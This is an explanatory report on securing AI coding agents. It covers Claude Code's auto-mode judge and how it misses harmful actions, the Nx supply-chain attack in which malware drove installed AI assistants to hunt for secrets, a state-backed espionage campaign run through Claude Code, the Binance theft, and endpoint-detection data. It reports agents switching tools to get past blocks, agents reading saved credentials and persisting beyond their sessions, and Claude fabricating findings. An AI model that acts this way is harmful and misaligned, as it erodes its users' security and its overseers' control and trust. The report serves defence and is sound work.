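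When a session enters auto mode, the harness suspends any rule that allows every use of an interpreter, such as all shell or all Python commands, and restores it when the session leaves the mode. Narrow rules, such as one for running the project's tests, stay in force. Anthropic explains that if the broad rules stayed active, "the commands most capable of causing damage" would never reach the judge. Almost any program can count as an interpreter, and Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

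The judge receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the judge to a bad decision. It also withholds the output of tools, where planted instructions are most likely to arrive. As a result, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the judge's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

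Anthropic instructs the judge to assess what an action would do, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the judge should consider the program. It should also decide whether the user authorised the action or merely asked for something related. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The judge should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

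A denylist can't make that distinction. But the judge still has to predict a command's effect from text before the command runs, and it can be wrong about the effect or the user's wishes.

To save time and money, the judge works in two passes. The first gives a bare yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only flagged actions go to the second, in which the model reasons before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates:

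| Test set | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass makes the judge usable, because developers would soon switch off a judge that blocked one harmless action in twelve. But it also lets through more of the actions the judge is meant to stop. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

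Anthropic's later tests are more favourable. The judge blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the judge with artificial cases. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users choose their mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

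In another commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the result is weak evidence of how much the judge contributes. Anthropic ran or commissioned all these tests on its own product, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

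When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and may look for a safer way to continue. An interactive session goes back to asking the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Codex has a comparable feature called Auto-review. According to OpenAI, a second agent receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

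### Where lists are useful

Lists are much faster than a judge. Comparing a command with a few dozen patterns takes almost no time, while each separate call to a judge requires sending part of the conversation to a model and waiting for an answer. Lists are also readable, so a team can keep its rules alongside its code and discuss changes to them. In Codex, a rule's author can add a written reason and examples of commands that should and shouldn't match. Codex checks the examples when it loads the rule.

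A rule in a list also gives the same result for the same text every time. If a user tells Claude in conversation not to send changes to the server, the judge will treat this as a prohibition, but the harness sometimes shortens long conversations, which may remove the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule "for a hard guarantee", although this covers only commands that the rule matches.

A deny or ask rule that matches a command's usual form is often enough to prevent an accident. An agent that misunderstands a request has no reason to disguise the command, so it will probably write it in that form. Anthropic records internal incidents in which an agent deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, and tried to change the structure of a production database. A rule could have caught these commands if someone had written one.

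Prompt injection is harder to stop with a command list, because the attacker may know what is on it. Many projects publish their rules along with their code, and Chen and Lin assume an attacker who has read them. An agent can also get around a rule without any attacker, if it responds to a refusal by looking for another way to finish the job. Anthropic's harness includes an instruction not to do this after the judge blocks an action, but the instruction doesn't enforce anything.

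Allow rules work best for frequent commands with limited effects, such as viewing pull requests or running tests in a project the developer trusts. Ask rules suit the few commands with serious consequences, such as releasing software to customers, provided approval prompts are rare enough that people still read them. Deny rules are useful for commands that nobody on the project needs, especially if the refusal message can include an approved alternative for the agent to use.

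Denying an entire tool is stronger than denying particular commands. If a developer denies Claude Code's shell tool, the harness removes it from the tools available to the model, so the agent can't call it however it words the command. This suits an agent that only needs to read and edit documents, but a coding agent usually needs the shell to build and test its work.

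## Intrusions in which attackers directed legitimate agents

Command lists and second-model judges are meant to keep an agent within what its user asked for, so they help much less when an attacker gives the instructions. In August 2025, attackers put malicious code into Nx, an open-source tool that builds and tests JavaScript projects. On each computer it reached, the code looked for AI coding assistants the developer had installed and prompted them to search for sensitive files.

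*Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) describes the Nx compromise as one of the first documented supply chain attacks to abuse AI tools in this way. A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. Developers download Nx about 4.6 million times a week from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

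### How malicious versions of Nx reached developers

The attackers stole a token that let them publish packages as the Nx team without breaking into npm. According to *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account of the incident (Strumpflohner, 2025), the attackers exploited an injection vulnerability in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs on a project's code. Such a vulnerability lets an outsider's text end up in a command that an interpreter runs.

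Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* (2025) traces the flaw to a workflow (a file that defines such jobs) that a contributor had submitted five days earlier. Snyk adds that Claude Code is thought to have written the contribution. If so, a coding agent's mistake let attackers reach other coding agents, although the project still had to accept the change.

The times below combine Snyk's dates with timelines from two other security companies, StepSecurity and Safety. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* appears to use US Eastern time, so its times are given here with four hours added.

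| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 August | A contributor submits the flawed workflow |
| 24 August | A malicious change makes the workflow send the publishing token to the attackers |
| 26 August | The attackers begin publishing malicious releases |
| 27 August, 03:52 | An owner of the Nx organisation revokes the compromised account's access |
| 27 August, 03:57 | The maintainers revoke all npm tokens that can publish Nx |
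| 27 August, 05:53 | The maintainers publish a security advisory |
| 27 August, 07:33 | The maintainers discover that their extension for the VS Code editor installed malicious versions automatically |
| 27 August, 09:05 | GitHub makes the repositories of stolen data private |
| 27 August, 12:33 | The maintainers release an extension that no longer installs Nx automatically |
| 27 August, 15:57 | npm requires two-factor authentication for all Nx maintainers and disables publishing by token |
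| 28 August | Attackers use stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public |

Snyk and StepSecurity say the malicious releases were available for about 5 hours and 20 minutes. Strumpflohner puts it at four hours.

According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Mondoo's *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*, the malicious code scanned the computer's files, collected credentials and posted them to GitHub in a repository under the victim's own account. Developers' computers connect to GitHub all day, so a firewall that allowed only approved hosts would probably have included GitHub and let the stolen data through.

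Estimates of the damage vary. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI Tools to compromise NX developer package* estimates that about 1,400 developers were affected, based on the number of repositories the malware created. Hive Pro, a security company, reports more than 1,700 affected users and 20,000 stolen files. The Hacker News' *Malicious Nx Packages in ‘s1ngularity’ Attack* gives a figure of 2,349 leaked GitHub, cloud and AI credentials in its headline. For the second wave, BeyondMachines reports more than 5,500 affected repositories and Hive Pro at least 6,700. The counts may differ partly because researchers made them at different times while GitHub was hiding the evidence to protect the victims.

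Developers who had installed a malicious version could still have avoided the second wave, which began more than a day after the advisory and relied on tokens stolen in the first wave. Hive Pro notes that many of those tokens stayed valid for days. The advisory told users to replace their GitHub and npm credentials and anything else that might have been stored in their environment variables, the settings a system passes to the programs it starts. Doing this on 27 August would have made a developer's stolen GitHub tokens useless.

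### What the assistants contributed

The malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q. According to Hive Pro, it started them with insecure settings and used them to decide which files to steal.

The assistants gave the attackers no new access to the developer's files, so in that respect this was not a confused deputy attack. The malware was already running under her account and could open everything the assistants could.

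The assistants added judgement to the search. An ordinary script finds sensitive files by looking for names and patterns its author chose in advance, whereas an assistant can open an unfamiliar file and identify a password in it. The attackers could also leave part of the search out of their own code, which gave a malware scanner less to recognise. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) similarly describes a move from simple custom scripts to the problem-solving abilities of tools already on the victim's machine. The article dates the attack to mid-September and attributes it to phishing. The maintainers' account contradicts both points, but this doesn't affect the article's description of the technique.

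Wiz, a cloud security company, found that this part of the attack worked in hundreds of cases, but that the AI providers' safeguards sometimes made the assistants refuse. A refusal gave the developer only partial protection, because the malware's own code collected credentials whatever the assistant did.

Application control would not have flagged the assistant itself, which was a genuine program that the developer had installed on purpose. The misuse was also difficult for the assistant's harness to detect, because it treats the request at the start of a session as coming from the user, and a program running under the developer's account can supply that request as easily as she can. The hostile text arrived as the user's own instructions, unlike in an ordinary prompt injection.

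That would also have weakened a second-model judge like Claude Code's, which relies on the user's messages. If malware wrote those messages, a search for passwords would match the request exactly. The judge might still block the search as dangerous, but comparing it with the messages would make it look authorised.

An organisation could have limited the assistants by preventing anyone from running them without permission checks. An unexpected approval request would then have stopped some of the assistants' searches, or at least alerted the developer, but it would not have stopped the malware's own search. To prevent both kinds of search, the organisation would have had to keep the package off the computer or restrict what it could reach once installed.

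All accounts agree that the malicious Nx releases were available for less than six hours, so a team that installed only releases at least a day old would have avoided them all. At its average rate, Nx is downloaded from npm roughly 146,000 times in 5 hours and 20 minutes, about a hundred times the number of known victims. Part of the gap is probably due to projects that specify exact package versions and so kept downloading an older, clean Nx.

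However, waiting delays security fixes as well as malware, and it works only if somebody else finds the problem first. BeyondMachines reports that people detected the Nx malware partly because developers investigated the crashes it caused. Malware that caused no crashes might have lasted longer than a day.

The Nx maintainers moved to npm's Trusted Publishers system, in which npm accepts releases from a specified automated workflow instead of from anyone holding a long-lived token. That removes the kind of token the attackers stole. It wouldn't stop someone who took control of the approved workflow, but every release now also needs manual approval. According to Safety, outside contributors' automated jobs now need the team's approval too, which addresses the way this attack began.

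### An espionage campaign run with the attackers' own agent

In the Nx attack, the victims had installed the assistants themselves, but in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers supplied the agent. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a small number of them.

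The group connected Claude to widely available tools for testing network security, such as scanners and password crackers, and relied very little on custom malware. The attackers supplied these tools rather than finding them on the victims' computers, so this isn't strictly living off the land. But defenders face much the same difficulty, because legitimate security testers use the same tools.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from studying a network to attacking it. The percentage doesn't measure how much Claude's work mattered. For example, if an agent makes 900 routine checks and a person makes the 100 choices that determine where to look, the agent has done 90% of the work, but the operation might still fail without the person.

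Claude's errors also limited the campaign. It overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as new or as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. Some compared Claude's role to that of older attack tools, which have automated parts of intrusions for many years. Others objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that help other defenders look for the same attacker. Without them, outsiders can't check the percentage or most of the other details. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed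 from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The company had reasons to publicise the case, because it sells the agent and presents it as a tool for defenders, but it would gain little from inventing a story in which spies successfully misused its product.

The attackers had set up Claude Code themselves rather than hijacking another operator's agent. Its trusted status came from Anthropic's service, which gave the group accounts and accepted a false explanation of the work's purpose. Inside the victims' networks, the attackers relied on the authority of stolen credentials.

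Restricting which agents could run on the victims' computers would have made no difference, because the agent ran elsewhere. After noticing suspicious activity in September 2025, Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. For the victims, the useful controls were those that work against human intruders, such as limited account permissions and alerts on unusual logins. An agent making several requests per second may be easier to notice than a person, if monitoring is set up to look for it.

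### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Five days later, Binance published its initial findings and listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, but North Korea denies involvement.

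The attack on Binance took nearly five months. In June, an engineer on the team that runs its wallet systems searched for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. A person familiar with the incident told Reuters that the malicious version was in a search advertisement, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance detected the problem, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned his role and his colleagues' names.

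In September, they approached a different engineer with a fake job offer. After two interviews, he downloaded a coding assignment onto his work computer. Malware in the assignment replaced his Python version manager with a malicious copy and used the copy to start a shell. Binance's endpoint security didn't detect the malware. A hash rule would have blocked the replacement, but few organisations could keep such rules up to date on a developer's computer.

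The AI tool came into use on 20 October. The attackers used it, together with the compromised computer, to take control of the computers of two engineers on the wallet team. One of them, the engineer from June, had a token on his computer that let him deploy containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. On 29 October the attackers used his stolen credentials to log in to the other wallet engineer's computer. They then deployed a container and ran a script that led to the theft.

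The news reports agree that the tool helped the attackers reach those two engineers, but differ on how. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) notes that Binance hasn't disclosed which of the tool's functions the attackers abused. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, which goes further than Binance's published wording. It also says the attackers took over the engineers' wallets, while The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months* says they took over work computers. The Business Times' version fits the later steps better. Dientuungdung.vn's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026) notes that the company does not conclude that the AI made the unauthorised transfers itself. All of these accounts rest on Binance's preliminary findings, which outside specialists have not yet reviewed.

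The missing detail matters because it determines which control would have helped. If the tool had its own permission to run commands on many employees' computers, it was a confused deputy, and the remedy is to reduce its permissions or make it check who is making the request. If it acted only with the first engineer's permissions, Binance had given him a way to reach his colleagues' machines even without AI. A third possibility is that the attackers used the tool to send colleagues something malicious, which the recipients trusted because it came from inside the company. Limiting the tool's permissions would do little to prevent that.

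In each of these versions, the attackers could use the internal tool because they were working from an employee's computer. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

### Limiting the loss after the AI tool

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* that most of the attack would have worked the same way in a company with no AI. He lists the infected software, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permissions, none of which needed a language model. The attackers might have found another way to the wallet team without Binance's internal AI tool, but it could have taken longer and given Binance more time to notice.

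The stored deployment token was probably a better place to stop the attackers. If deployments to the wallet systems had required a second engineer's approval from a separate device, one person's token would not have been enough. But the attackers controlled two engineers' computers, so the approval would have had to come from someone else or depend on something malware couldn't operate, such as a physical security key.

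Binance also had some time to detect them. Gândul's *Culisele jafului cripto de 6,3 miliarde $* (2026) reports that the attackers were active on the last engineer's computer from 17:15 on the day of the theft. The first large transfers began at 20:05 UTC. If both times are in the same time zone, Binance had almost three hours to notice that someone had logged in to one engineer's computer with another engineer's credentials. Comparing logins with a baseline of normal activity can reveal this kind of event.

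The transfers happened faster than people could respond. The thieves moved 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets in four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the thieves weren't using the normal withdrawal process. They had also used Binance's signing service to give their own program partial control over one of the company's Ethereum wallets. Ethereum's blockchain, its public record of transactions, stored that permission, so it stayed in force after the suspension. According to Mynavi News, the permission took longer to revoke because several parties jointly held the wallet's key, an arrangement meant to prevent theft. The last unauthorised transfer took place at 23:56 UTC. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

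Jonathan Alexander, chief technology officer of the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin, asks in *Binance hack reveals crypto's uphill battle against hackers* (2026) why exchanges don't have stronger circuit breakers, which automatically stop transfers when too much money leaves too quickly. These limits apply no matter who requests the transfer, so they would work against an attacker, a misdirected agent or an engineer who made a mistake.

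The limit is hard to set because an exchange has to let customers withdraw their money during a panic. After Binance reopened, it processed $4.65 billion in withdrawals in nine and a half hours, according to dientuungdung.vn, or about $490 million an hour. The thieves took about $1.6 billion an hour. A limit set at the rate of those legitimate withdrawals would still have allowed them to take about $1.9 billion in the time the theft lasted. Separate limits for each wallet, and a person's approval for unusually large transfers, could reduce the loss further. But the limits would have to apply to every transaction the signing service approves, because the thieves bypassed the normal withdrawal process.

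## Sophos's measurements of coding agents on Windows

The security company CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, according to The Hacker News (2026). Behavioural detection is meant to catch intruders who don't use malware, but coding agents now trigger it while doing ordinary work. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, measures how this happens on Windows computers the company protects.

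### How behavioural detection works

Behavioural detection starts with a sensor on each computer that records events such as new processes, file changes, network connections and requests for protected data. It also records each process's parent, the process that started it. A process's ancestry is the chain of parents that led to it. In the earlier chart example, the harness started a shell and the shell started Python, so Python's ancestry leads back to the agent.

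Ancestry helps because the same event can be normal or alarming depending on what led to it. Administrators open PowerShell every day, but a word processor that starts PowerShell just after opening an email attachment has probably opened a malicious document. Rules can also look for sequences, such as a program downloading a file, running it and then contacting an unfamiliar host. Legitimate installers do each of these things too, so a match suggests an attack but doesn't prove one, and rule writers have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

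A blocking rule stops the activity it matches, while a silent rule only records the match for analysts or other rules to use later. Sophos groups its rules by tactic, the purpose an action would serve in an intrusion, mostly following MITRE's catalogue.

### What Sophos counted

Sophos took seven days of data from June 2026 and selected the rule matches in processes descended from an AI agent. It counted unique machines rather than events, so an agent that repeated a blocked command on one computer didn't inflate the total.

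| Tactic | What the rules look for | Share of blocking matches | Share of silent matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | Reading saved passwords and other secrets | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution | Running code in ways intruders often do | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | Hiding activity from defenders | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control | Communicating with an intruder's computer | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

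Another 4.1% of the blocking matches came from a protection that Sophos turns on when a computer appears to be under attack. In every such case Sophos examined, the agent was trying to run a program that few other computers had. None of the programs appeared malicious.

The names of the silent categories sound worse than the activity behind them. Sophos attributes the matches to agents making network calls, starting other processes and writing commands in ways that overlap with intruders' habits. It did not find that outsiders were controlling the agents. "Evasion" is also a broad label. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, MITRE split the category in April 2026 into stealth, where activity blends in, and defence impairment, where an intruder disables security tools. The agent activity Sophos describes fits stealth much better than defence impairment.

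### What the agents did

In one case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's own website using a built-in Windows utility that intruders also use for downloads, and Sophos's software blocked it. After trying several variations over ten minutes, the agent switched to a second built-in utility, which Sophos also blocked. Sophos says that changing tools after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, which can't adapt. Agents now do it routinely, because trying another approach is part of what makes them useful.

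Another case involved GStack, a widely used skill pack (a bundle of instructions and tools that extends what an agent can do). When Claude Code used a GStack skill for operating a web browser, this led to PowerShell decrypting data that the browser had stored. Windows encrypts such data under the user's account, so a program running under that account can generally have Windows decrypt it. The agent had inherited this ability with the rest of the user's authority. The rule that blocked this decryption accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access matches.

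Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, whose contents run whenever the user logs in. Sophos blocked this too. Intruders use the folder to keep their access after a restart, and Sophos doesn't expect a coding agent to write there.

Sophos's records show what the agents did but not what the users wanted. Sophos calls the browser case "almost certainly benign" because of the skill's known purpose. In the installer case, the genuine download address supports an innocent explanation. Sophos says it can't confirm the intent behind the startup script because it didn't have the script's contents, although the file's name suggested it would launch an ordinary application.

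Sophos is less reassuring about a session in which the user had turned off permission prompts. Claude Code closed the user's browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's saved credentials, and listed the credentials stored in Windows. Sophos asks whether this was malicious but says only that the activity would be enough to bring in an analyst.

The published examples do not include the users' requests or what the agents had read. A planted instruction could have produced the same processes in the same order.

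### What the shares leave out

The data cover one company's customers for one week, on Windows only. The percentages show how the matches were divided among tactics, but not how often agents set off a rule. Sophos doesn't report how many machines ran agents, how many sessions they ran or how many of those sessions led to a match, so readers can't tell whether one session in ten or one in 10,000 touched saved credentials.

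Sophos doesn't give the number of machines with matches either, but the percentages suggest it was small. The three largest blocking shares correspond to 41, 21 and 3 machines out of 73, and no smaller total fits all three. Within credential access, the shares for the four rules correspond to 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47, which can exceed 41 because one machine can set off several rules. Much larger totals could also produce these percentages, so this is uncertain. If the total was 73, ten more machines running the GStack skill would have raised credential access from 56% to about 61%.

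Sophos calls the data a first pass and says the shift in what counts as normal activity "is not large yet". The examples are stronger evidence than the percentages, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a benign agent can behave like an intruder.

### Intezer's count of alerts

A larger dataset comes from Intezer, which sells automated investigation of security alerts. Fishbein's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) covers about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers, of which about 73,000 (0.43%) related to AI. The monthly number of these AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

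Fishbein classified 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, meaning legitimate activity that set off a rule. Another 5.8% were genuine risks without a confirmed compromise, such as an agent running with its permission prompts disabled. The remaining 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks, which were phishing that used AI companies' names as bait. Fishbein says none of them was carried out by an organisation's own agent.

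All these figures come from Intezer's own report, and the company benefits if customers believe that most alerts need no human attention. Its system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically. If it misclassified a hijacked agent as a developer's ordinary tool, that alert would be counted as noise. The 685% growth figure is also uncertain. Fishbein's conclusion gives an 18-fold rise in six months, which doesn't match and may refer to a different period. Intezer was also adding customers during the study, and the report doesn't explain whether the growth figure allows for this.

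Severity labels were a poor indicator of danger. One rule at one customer produced 55% of the alerts that Intezer's system rated critical. The rule was meant to catch intruders moving tools between computers, but a developer's agent triggered it while preparing a shell environment.

Intezer's percentages can't substitute for the figures missing from Sophos's data, because Intezer counted alerts instead of machines and included phishing emails and employees signing in to AI services. The proportion of benign cases also depends on how much filtering came first. Sophos's *Fake AI, real malware* examines 86 cases tagged for AI involvement that its managed response team handled over a year. Of these, 34 involved real adversaries, 25 were benign developer tools and 27 merely contained an AI keyword. Real attacks made up a far larger share than in Intezer's data, probably because the cases had already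 been through some filtering.

CrowdStrike's most quoted figure on the subject is ambiguous. In its threat hunting report, CrowdStrike puts detection leads triggered by AI agents at 2.5 times "the rate" of leads triggered by people. CrowdStrike (2026) presents this as a difference in the number of leads on its blog, but as a difference in growth in a news release. If agent leads rose from 100 to 150 while human leads rose from 1,000 to 1,200, agent leads would have grown 2.5 times as fast but would still be far fewer.

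### Why most alerts can be false

A rule can catch most attacks and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this statistical point to security software. Let *h* be the share of sessions that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile sessions that a rule catches, and *f* the share of benign sessions that set it off. The probability that an alert is real is then:

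*P*(hostile | alert) = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Suppose a rule catches 90% of hostile agent sessions and fires on 5% of benign ones. These rates are invented because nobody has published real ones for coding agents. The table shows the expected results over a million sessions.

| | One hostile session in 1,000 | One hostile session in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile sessions | 1,000 | 100 |
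| Alerts from hostile sessions | 900 | 90 |
| Benign sessions | 999,000 | 999,900 |
| Alerts from benign sessions | 49,950 | 49,995 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.8% | 0.18% |

If one session in 1,000 is hostile, a rule that caught every hostile session would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of benign sessions would raise that share from 1.8% to about 15%.

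Axelsson gave the example of a small network that logged a million records a day, about 20 of which came from intrusions. Even a system that flagged all 20 could raise a false alarm on only about one in 100,000 records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. He doubted that detection systems could achieve such a low rate, and expected staff to learn to ignore the alarms. Anthropic's paid testers likewise became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as permission requests accumulated.

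Large security companies handle the problem with heavy filtering. CrowdStrike reports 14 million detection leads a day and about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or roughly one notification per 140,000 leads. Automated systems sort the leads first, so a lead is a much weaker signal than an alarm that somebody has to answer.

Even when an alert is right only 1.8% of the time, a session that sets it off is about 18 times as likely to be hostile as one chosen at random. Combining the alert with other evidence can make it worth an analyst's time. If a second rule had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 24% of the sessions that set off both would be hostile. Requiring both would reduce the share of attacks caught from 90% to 81%. The mistakes probably wouldn't be fully independent, though, since Codex set off two different rules while trying to complete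 one harmless download.

Blocking rules cause a different problem, because they act without waiting for an analyst. In the invented example, they would interrupt nearly 50,000 benign sessions in a million. Some of the agents would find an acceptable alternative, but others would fail at their tasks, and their users would ask for an exemption.

### Exempting known agents

The simplest exemption turns off every rule for a known agent and anything it starts. In the example with one hostile session in 1,000, this would remove all 49,950 false alarms and also the 900 real ones.

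Such an exemption has the same weakness as approving a program by name, because it applies no matter who is instructing the agent. It would also extend to Python, PowerShell and every utility the agent started. Unlike an application allowlist, it would remove behavioural detection. In the Nx attack, the malware told victims' assistants to search for secrets, and an exemption for those assistants would have covered that search.

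Keeping every rule unchanged isn't practical either. One rule in Sophos's data, more than five years old, detects a way of formatting PowerShell commands that intruders used to disguise them. Agents now format harmless commands similarly, so Sophos has narrowed the rule to reduce false alarms. The formatting does no harm by itself, so narrowing the rule weakens detection only slightly if other rules still cover what the command does.

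Sophos recommends adjusting some rules for known agents and leaving others in force. The Hacker News describes how defenders could do this for routine execution alerts, by limiting an exception to processes started by a particular agent, to its working folder, or to downloads from reputable sources. An exception based only on the agent's name would still grant trust by application, though for fewer rules. Requiring the agent, folder and source to match would be safer, because it would allow the Python installer without giving the agent a general right to download programs.

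Credential rules are worth keeping because an agent can expose secrets without any attacker. Fishbein describes an agent on a Mac that copied every secret in the system's password store to a temporary file to get the one token it needed. The agent was doing what its user wanted, but any other program that could read the file could have taken the secrets. Elastic, another security company, has a rule for this kind of risk called *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, which raises an alert when an AI tool opens credential files, browser data or similar material.

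In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In its analysis of the intrusion, Elastic advises more broadly against "whole-tool trust". It recommends keeping rules for credential access, unusual destinations and persistence (arranging for a program to keep running or start again later), even when an approved agent started the process. These rules concern effects, so they remain useful whichever program the agent chooses.

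This policy prevents some legitimate work. GStack's browser skill, for example, may stop working for a developer who uses it to test websites. Her organisation could give the agent a separate browser profile containing only test accounts, so that it doesn't need her saved data. The organisation could also distribute approved copies of Python through its usual software service. These changes take effort, but they remove the cause of the false alarm and leave the rule in place for everyone else.

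Switching off the mode that skips permission prompts would also help. Fishbein found that sessions started in this mode were both the main security risk from agents and the largest source of false alarms.

### Connecting an alert to a session

Suspicious activity that a computer's user knew nothing about used to suggest an intruder. Fishbein points out that analysts must now check first whether an agent did it. Agents usually run under the user's account, so analysts can't tell from the account name in the log.

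A detection rule from Elastic (2026) looks for the names of common AI tools in the ancestry of any process that caused an alert. It groups the alerts by computer and agent process, and reports a group only if it contains at least two different detections. According to Elastic, an earlier version reported individual alerts. The newer rule looks back only nine minutes each time it runs, so it can miss a connection between events that are hours apart.

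An agent can also disappear from the ancestry of processes it set up. Elastic describes a Claude Code session in July 2026 that used free tunnelling services to make a service on a developer's Mac laptop reachable from the internet. The session logged in to the public address with a password and retrieved business figures. It also installed background jobs that would keep the connection running after a restart. macOS starts such jobs, so their later activity no longer has the agent as an ancestor. This is another reason to keep persistence rules in force for agents, since installation may be the last time the activity is easy to attribute.

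Elastic offers two explanations for the session. The user may have been managing a private dashboard remotely with the agent's help, or something more serious may have been happening. Several days of process, file and network records did not show which explanation was correct. Elastic recommends recording both and keeping such alerts open, even when a trusted agent is involved.

A record of the agent's session could supply some of the missing information by showing the user's request, the tool call that started each process, what the agent had read and any approvals the user gave. In the Mac case, an analyst could check whether the user had asked for the dashboard to be public. In Sophos's browser case, the analyst could check whether the user had asked for browser automation or the instruction first appeared in a web page. Organisations would need to store these records away from the agent's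 computer, as CISA and its partners advised for other logs in 2024. They would also need to restrict who can read the records, which may contain source code and passwords.

Session records can still mislead an analyst. In the Nx attack, the record would have shown what looked like the user's own request. The analyst would also need the assistant's process ancestry, which would show that a package installation had started the assistant.

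Attribution also affects what an organisation should fix. In two of Sophos's response cases, a malicious software package had run on a customer's computer, but Sophos couldn't establish whether a person or an agent had installed it. If an agent did, the organisation should limit what its agents can install without review. That limit would not have stopped a person from installing the package.

Counting alerts by session would also let a company work out what fraction of its agents' sessions set off each rule, a rate missing from Sophos's data. The company could investigate a random sample of those sessions to estimate how many were benign. After narrowing a rule, it could check whether false alarms had fallen and test the rule against simulated attacks to make sure it still caught them.

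## Operating-system sandboxes for coding agents

A sandbox limits what a process and its children can reach, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits. It takes away part of the process's authority before the process starts, whereas behavioural detection examines what a process does once it is running with the full authority of the user's account.

When the analyst's agent drew a chart in the earlier example, the operating system checked each file access only against her account's permissions. In a sandbox, it also checks access against rules for which files and network hosts the process may use. The same rules apply whether the agent uses Python, PowerShell or a file-copying utility.

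### How the operating system enforces a limit

Programs can't open files or network connections by themselves. They ask the kernel, the central part of the operating system, by making a system call, and the kernel either does the work or returns an error. Let *A* be the set of accesses that the account permits and *S* the set that the sandbox permits. A process in the sandbox can directly make only the accesses that belong to both sets:

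*A* ∩ *S*

A sandbox can't give a process any access that its account lacks. The kernel applies the sandbox's limits to the running process rather than to the command's text, so they hold however the model words a command.

macOS includes a sandbox framework called Seatbelt. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex gives Seatbelt a profile, a set of rules that matches the mode the user has chosen, and runs commands under it.

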